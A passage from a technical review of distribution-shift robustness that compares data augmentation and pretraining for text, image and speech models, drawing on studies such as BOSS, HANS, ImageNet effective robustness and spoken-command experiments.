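Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that many earlier tests used shifts that were too small. Their model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. They therefore built BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from different sources. They chose the test datasets partly for causing large drops in performance, so BOSS overstates the drop a developer should expect from a typical change of source.

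The table compares T5 with ordinary fine-tuning, T5 fine-tuned with EDA, and GPT-3.5 Turbo given instructions but no examples. The first dataset listed for each task is in-distribution for the fine-tuned models.

| Test | T5 | T5 with EDA | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon | 90.9% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| Sentiment: difficult sentences (DynaSent) | 47.4% | 46.4% | 74.5% |
| Sentiment: tweets | 49.9% | 48.0% | 68.3% |
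| Sentiment: film review excerpts | 75.2% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| Entailment: MNLI | 89.4% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Entailment: ANLI | 36.2% | 34.5% | 46.8% |
| Entailment: contracts | 37.1% | 46.3% | 50.8% |
| Entailment: GPT-3's examples (WANLI) | 63.3% | 46.4% | 49.0% |

EDA made little difference to sentiment. It lowered accuracy on MNLI by 24 points, whereas Gokhale and colleagues found a loss of only 2.4 points on SNLI, so the settings used on MNLI may have been unsuitable. EDA's 9-point gain on contracts is also doubtful. Two other models, prompted without examples, both scored exactly 46.3% on contracts, which suggests that a model can reach this score by always giving the same answer.

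None of the five robustness methods in the study helped on every dataset for any task. The most successful was FreeLB, which during training makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers that represent each word. It improved results on more than half of the datasets, usually by a few points at most.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did far better than T5 on DynaSent and tweets, but it did worse than a small fine-tuned model at finding names in legal documents, with an F1 of 30.3 compared with 48.0. These results date from 2023, and current language models are much more capable, so the cases where GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse are poor evidence of what prompting can achieve now.

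The BOSS results also make robustness harder to measure. On most tasks, out-of-distribution scores rose linearly with in-distribution scores, as calculations of effective robustness usually assume. But as models improved on MNLI, their ANLI scores first fell and then rose, so robustness estimates based on a single fitted line would be wrong for many of these models.

### Why pretraining might help

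Pretrained models may lose less accuracy under shift partly because their pretraining text already covers the target domain. A classifier trained on product reviews may work on film reviews because its pretraining text included writing about films. If this were the whole explanation, the advantage would disappear in domains missing from the pretraining text. The amount of text is clearly not enough by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, a set of word representations used in older networks, was trained on about 840 billion. Networks using GloVe still usually lost more accuracy under shift.

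Pretraining may also provide better features, or internal representations that stay useful when the wording changes. A classifier that learns from "flimsy" could then also recognize "shoddy". If pretrained features were sufficient, training only a final layer on top of them should work well. Yang and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa Base on MNLI, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Training the final layer first and then the whole network did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Pretrained features may therefore be a good starting point, but the network still needs to adapt them to the task.

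A third possibility is that pretraining discourages shortcuts, such as assuming that a statement follows from a passage because it repeats the same words. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where random guessing scores 50%. BERT Base scored 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5% with it, and RoBERTa Large scored 77.1%.

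In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, every word of the statement also appears in the passage, yet the statement does not follow. When Tu and colleagues removed these and similar counterexamples to the shortcut, the accuracy of most pretrained models on HANS fell almost to chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen examples had no such effect. Pretraining therefore seems to help models learn from a few counterexamples, but the models still need them.

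Augmentation can still help by supplying the missing counterexamples. Tu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding a small number of such examples greatly improved results, but the developer had to know the shortcut in advance. Some patterns also need many examples. Models needed almost 12,000 targeted examples to reach about 90% accuracy at recognizing when swapping words changes a question's meaning, as it does with "smart" and "dumb" in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?"

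*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024), which is not specific to text, reaches the compatible conclusion that pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but does not correct biases in those data. The study illustrates this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. Suppose the features are words in reviews. If "flimsy" never occurs in the fine-tuning reviews, it keeps its weight from pretraining, which may be useful. If "horror" occurs mostly in unfavorable reviews, fine-tuning gives it an unfavorable weight, whatever its weight was before.

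Larger models can also have this problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3 models on preferred and rejected answers, and varied the share of examples that contained a misleading pattern. On one instruction-following task, increasing that share from 10% to 90% reduced accuracy from 42.4% to 38.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 37.4% to 35.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

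### Test data in pretraining text

Pretraining on text from a domain is a legitimate way to prepare a model for it, as long as the text excludes the test examples, whose answers the model may memorize. Public test sets are often on the web, so a dataset that is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning data may still have been in the pretraining data.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could have inflated the large language models' scores on BOSS. The only shift they consider certain for such models is a shift in time, where the test data was released after the pretraining data was collected. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning for their GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results. By contrast, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test datasets are out-of-distribution for the models.

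Smaller models can also have seen test passages during pretraining. BERT, for example, was pretrained partly on Wikipedia, which supplied the passages, but not the labels, for several common tests. If a model's advantage disappeared on newly written examples of the same kind and difficulty, memorization would be the likely explanation.

Contamination can also make augmentation look more useful than it is, because a language model that has memorized test examples could reproduce them when it generates new training text.

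### Prompted models and small classifiers

Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so there are no training examples to augment, but a developer can choose which examples to put in the prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, adding Amazon reviews to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on DynaSent from 74.5% to 77.2% but lowered its accuracy on tweets from 68.3% to 65.3%.

Developers can also fine-tune a large model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Evidence on augmentation in this setting is limited. Cegin and colleagues found gains from word insertion when few parameters were trained, but they measured those gains on in-distribution data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* warns against simple edits for large language models but does not measure their effect under natural shift.

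Developers still use small classifiers to check large amounts of text cheaply, for example to screen prompts sent to a chatbot. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to identify unsafe prompts and compared them with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model. The small models were more accurate in-distribution but less accurate on two of three other collections. They also wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

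Repeated training examples may have contributed to these false alarms. The training data repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts, which helped raise its unsafe share to 59%, compared with 53% in the test data. Richer training targets had a clearer benefit. Alderete and colleagues used LoRA to train a model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, which raised in-distribution accuracy by 4 points. Training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the reasons.

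Detecting AI-written text is another use for small classifiers. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) finds that fine-tuned RoBERTa Large detectors still lose accuracy in new domains. Adding more data from the original source does not close the gap, but adapting the detector with ten labeled examples of each class from the new domain improves results.

Researchers also continue to develop augmentation for pretrained language models. *SALAD* (2025) compares several methods on RoBERTa Large. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 94.1% on in-distribution sentiment classification and between 73.0% and 95.2% on four out-of-distribution datasets. Two of those four scores were higher than the in-distribution score, so augmentation had much more room to help on some shifts than on others.

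### Comparisons at unequal cost

Experiments on text augmentation usually start from a pretrained model, so they measure what augmentation adds to pretraining, not how well it would work in place of pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretrained transformers with older networks that also had different architectures, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by training BERT Base with and without pretraining, but they did not add augmentation to either version.

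The film review experiment by Xie, Dai and colleagues comes closer to a full comparison because it tested consistency training on networks with and without pretraining. Pretraining and consistency training each reduced errors substantially, and combining them worked best, so they complemented each other when labels were extremely scarce. But the test was in-distribution. Consistency training also used unlabeled reviews, so the gain did not come from rewording alone.

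Pretraining takes far more computation than making random word edits, but a developer who downloads a pretrained model does not have to repeat it. For a language without a good pretrained model, someone still has to do the pretraining, and the useful comparison is between spending a fixed budget on more text and spending it on altered copies of existing text.

Srivastava and Chiang's dialect experiments are among the few that compare augmentation with pretraining. Most of the benefit came from additional pretraining on unaltered text, not from the alterations.

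## How the evidence compares with image classification

Much of the research on natural shift, including the measure of effective robustness, began with image classifiers, models that assign a photograph to a category such as "goldfish" or "lighthouse". This research also raised the well-known concern that augmenting training data with artificial changes rarely helps models handle real ones. How far that concern applies to speech and text depends on how similar their shifts are to those in images.

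### Artificial corruptions and real shifts in images

Most of the image classification work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which included seven natural shifts. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new test set whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated fog, and −0.05 with effective robustness to deliberate attacks.

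More varied training data was the only intervention that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the fitted line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did no better than the line predicted. Training on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone does not explain the benefit.

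Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found augmentations that did help with some real shifts, as reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet was meant to contain only photographs. They also trained models to identify types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. The table gives error rates for several augmentations. AugMix combines simple random operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colors. DeepAugment passes the image through a network built to compress or enlarge images, while randomly altering the network's internal values.

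| Training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | North American shops | French shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Artistic styles | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | – | – |

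The two methods together reduced the error on renditions by almost 11 points and left the error on photographs about the same. No method helped much on images from France. The researchers attribute these results to image models' heavy reliance on surface texture. Augmentations that distort texture push a model to use shape as well, which helps it recognize a painting of a lighthouse but doesn't expose it to French architecture.

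The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Taori and colleagues measured 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R for the same combination of methods. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues also tested methods on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped with artificial corruptions helped with these too. Augmentation worked when it altered the property that differed in the new images. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtle ways that have not been fully listed, so nobody knows which properties to alter.

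### More recent image results

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average scores on 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with scores on real night, fog, rain and snow. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and less well than artificial frost did (0.680).

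Their answer to the title's question is a qualified yes, but the overall figure does not contradict the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues, because it comes from comparing raw scores. The 0.24 comes from comparing effective robustness, which corrects for in-distribution accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models before comparing their scores on different out-of-distribution tests.

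Training on web images has also changed what counts as a shift. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so the usual artificial corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on it. They invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Even on these, the best of the models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

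*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP, a type of model trained on captioned web images, did much worse on renditions such as drawings and paintings when its training data contained only natural images than when it trained on an equally large unfiltered sample. In an earlier result from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut the error on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains plenty of art, so this gain may also have come from renditions in the training data. Whisper's robustness to room echo probably comes from echoey recordings in its training data.

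Augmentation can still help pretrained image models. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), some augmentations did better than much larger models when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and the data contained no misleading correlations. They had no such advantage when the network was trained from scratch. Random word edits showed nearly the opposite pattern, since pretraining made them mostly redundant. *ForAug* (2025), which composes new training images in a controlled way, also generally improved robustness. Its gains on ImageNet itself shrank for smaller models that already had strong augmentation.

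### Why accuracies fall on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* tested how closely out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy. Across 219 ImageNet models, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy on ImageNetV2. Across 162 models that classify satellite images, a straight line explained 98.4% for images from later years. Longer training, a different model size or more data from the original source only moved a model along the line.

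The study offers a simple theory. Suppose the examples of two categories form two round clouds of points. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. If the model has no information about that direction and the points have many dimensions, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift)

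Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the logit does. If α/γ is 0.7, accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and 95% falls to 87.5%. A pretrained model can rise above the line if its pretraining data contain information about the direction of the shift. The same should be true of augmentation, which would explain why distorting texture helps with paintings but not with French shops.

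Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do not follow a linear trend. Among models that look for tumors in tissue slides, those with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one, which makes in-distribution accuracy almost useless for choosing a model. Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining and imaging, and strong augmentation greatly reduced the spread in accuracy.

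### The same test with spoken commands

Baranger and Maison looked for this line in speech. They also wanted to know whether noise would break it, because *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had shown that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative.

In one study, researchers built 40 classifiers of five designs, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters, to recognize 35 one-second spoken commands. They trained each on five versions of the data: unaltered, with masking and speed changes, with vehicle noise, with gunshots and explosions, and with both kinds of noise. The six test sets were the original commands, three noisy versions of them, and matching words from two other collections, Common Voice and one from Texas Instruments.

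Accuracy on noisy speech remained linearly related to accuracy on clean speech. Clean accuracy explained 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy when models were trained on clean speech, and over 87% when they were trained with noise. The relationship was weaker for speech from the other collections.

Noise training had raised the best error rate on Common Voice from 2.8% to 5.4%. Baranger and Maison then replaced the spectrogram with features from a large HuBERT model that had already learned to transcribe speech. With these features and noise training, the best error rate was 2.0% on Common Voice and 5.3% on familiar noises, slightly above the 4.8% with spectrograms. The pretrained features therefore more than offset the increase in errors on unfamiliar speakers. The best-model results do not include HuBERT without noise training, so they do not show whether noise training still increased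 errors.

To summarize all 40 models, the researchers used two measures. Let x and y be a model's accuracy on the clean test and on another test after ordinary training, and x′ and y′ the same accuracies after altered training. Then

F = average of (x′ − x) + (y′ − y)

R = average of |x − y| / |x′ − y′|, minus 1

F, called "fairness", measures the total gain in accuracy and has nothing to do with groups of people. R, called "robustness", measures how much the gap between the two accuracies shrinks.

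| Training | F, familiar noises | R, familiar noises | F, Common Voice | R, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and speed changes | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.006 | −0.07 |
| Vehicle noise | 0.18 | 3.05 | −0.06 | 30.41 |
| Gunshots and explosions | 0.12 | 1.23 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Both kinds of noise | 0.16 | 4.38 | −0.09 | 2.20 |

Accuracy fell in the setting with the very high value of 30.41. R is an average of ratios, and a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. If one model's gap shrank from 6 points to 0.005, its ratio would be 1,200, which would add 30 to an average over 40 models. Dividing the average gap before by the average gap after would avoid this.

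A different average would not fix R's other weakness, which is that the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse on clean speech. The Common Voice test also covers only 12 of the 35 commands, so there is no particular reason for a robust model to score the same on both tests. Baranger and Maison take the positive R on Common Voice as a sign that noise training made the models more robust. The negative F and the best model's higher error are better evidence, and they suggest the opposite.

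### The same test with questions about text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the corresponding test on SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They repeated the original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, aiming to change little besides the source of the text. They then evaluated over 100 existing models.

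On new Wikipedia articles, the models scored almost as well as before. Their average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper set, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their own scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so harder questions don't fully explain the models' drops. The models' scores again followed a linear trend, which explained 89% of the variation on Amazon. Some models trained on five more question-answering datasets scored above the trend, but many did not, much like the image models trained with extra data.

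*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* extended the test to 15 other datasets. Fully fine-tuned models stayed close to one trend regardless of architecture or size. So did models trained with FreeLB, which uses small adversarial changes and had been the most successful method in the BOSS benchmark. Models that answered from instructions alone, or with a few examples in the prompt, were above the trend. However, the best model prompted with examples did about as well out-of-distribution as the best fine-tuned model and scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Its greater effective robustness therefore did not reflect better performance on the new datasets.

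Neither study isolates the effect of word edits or paraphrasing, so text augmentation has no counterpart to the image experiments that compared dozens of augmented models with a fitted line.

### Where the comparison holds

Blur and room echo are easy to simulate because developers can start from the physics of lenses and rooms, although the artificial fog showed that this does not guarantee a good simulation. Speech has many shifts of this kind, including lost packets and differences in rooms, microphones and codecs, while text has almost none. Typing errors come closest, since developers can measure how often people make each kind. No formula turns a newspaper article into a Reddit post, or a North American shopfront into a French one, and accents and specialist vocabulary are similarly hard to simulate.

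Augmentation can also make labels wrong more easily in speech and text than in images. A distorted photograph usually keeps its label until the object is unrecognizable. Li, Klein and colleagues set their strongest distortions at a level where either people or a standard model could only guess. A recording no longer matches its transcript once a single word is drowned out, whereas a photograph of a half-hidden dog still shows a dog. Text labels are the easiest to invalidate, since changing one word can reverse the label and still leave a fluent sentence.

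Image, text and speech research all have tests of natural shift, but few isolate one cause. In image research, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and two other familiar variants of ImageNet. Question answering has at least 15 alternatives to SQuAD, but most differ from it in both the text and how people wrote the questions. Speech collections usually differ in speakers, equipment and subject at once. The AMI meeting collection is a useful exception, because headset and distant microphones recorded the same words at the same time.

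Speech and text researchers have done less than image researchers to compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Most of their augmentation experiments compare only a few models with and without the method. Such comparisons are also harder in speech because word error rate can exceed 100%, while the logit and probit transformations need a score between 0% and 100%. Image research has had unfair comparisons too. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that when the DomainBed benchmark tested 14 methods under the same conditions, much of the progress reported earlier turned out to come from inconsistent evaluation.

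### Why far-field speech is different

The doubt that Taori and colleagues raised about artificial changes applies poorly to far-field speech. Echo and background noise account for much of the difference between distant and close recordings, and a program can add both. When Ko and colleagues added them to training data, word error rate fell by about 21 points on real far-field recordings but changed by less than half a point on ordinary telephone calls. Better general accuracy cannot explain a difference that large. Simulation rarely closes the whole gap, but few image augmentations have helped as much with a natural shift.

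Augmentation does not always have to imitate the shift. In Google's large masking study, blanking out parts of clean training speech worked better than adding simulated noise when models were tested on telephone calls and videos. This is somewhat like image classification, where DeepAugment's odd distortions help models classify paintings.

The spoken-command results are compatible with the far-field ones. Baranger and Maison's natural tests changed both the speakers and the recording conditions, and vehicle noise does not simulate a new voice. Choosing one of 35 commands is also closer to classifying an image than to transcribing a conversation. None of these studies has fitted the same kind of line to a large set of full speech recognizers trained with and without simulated room acoustics.
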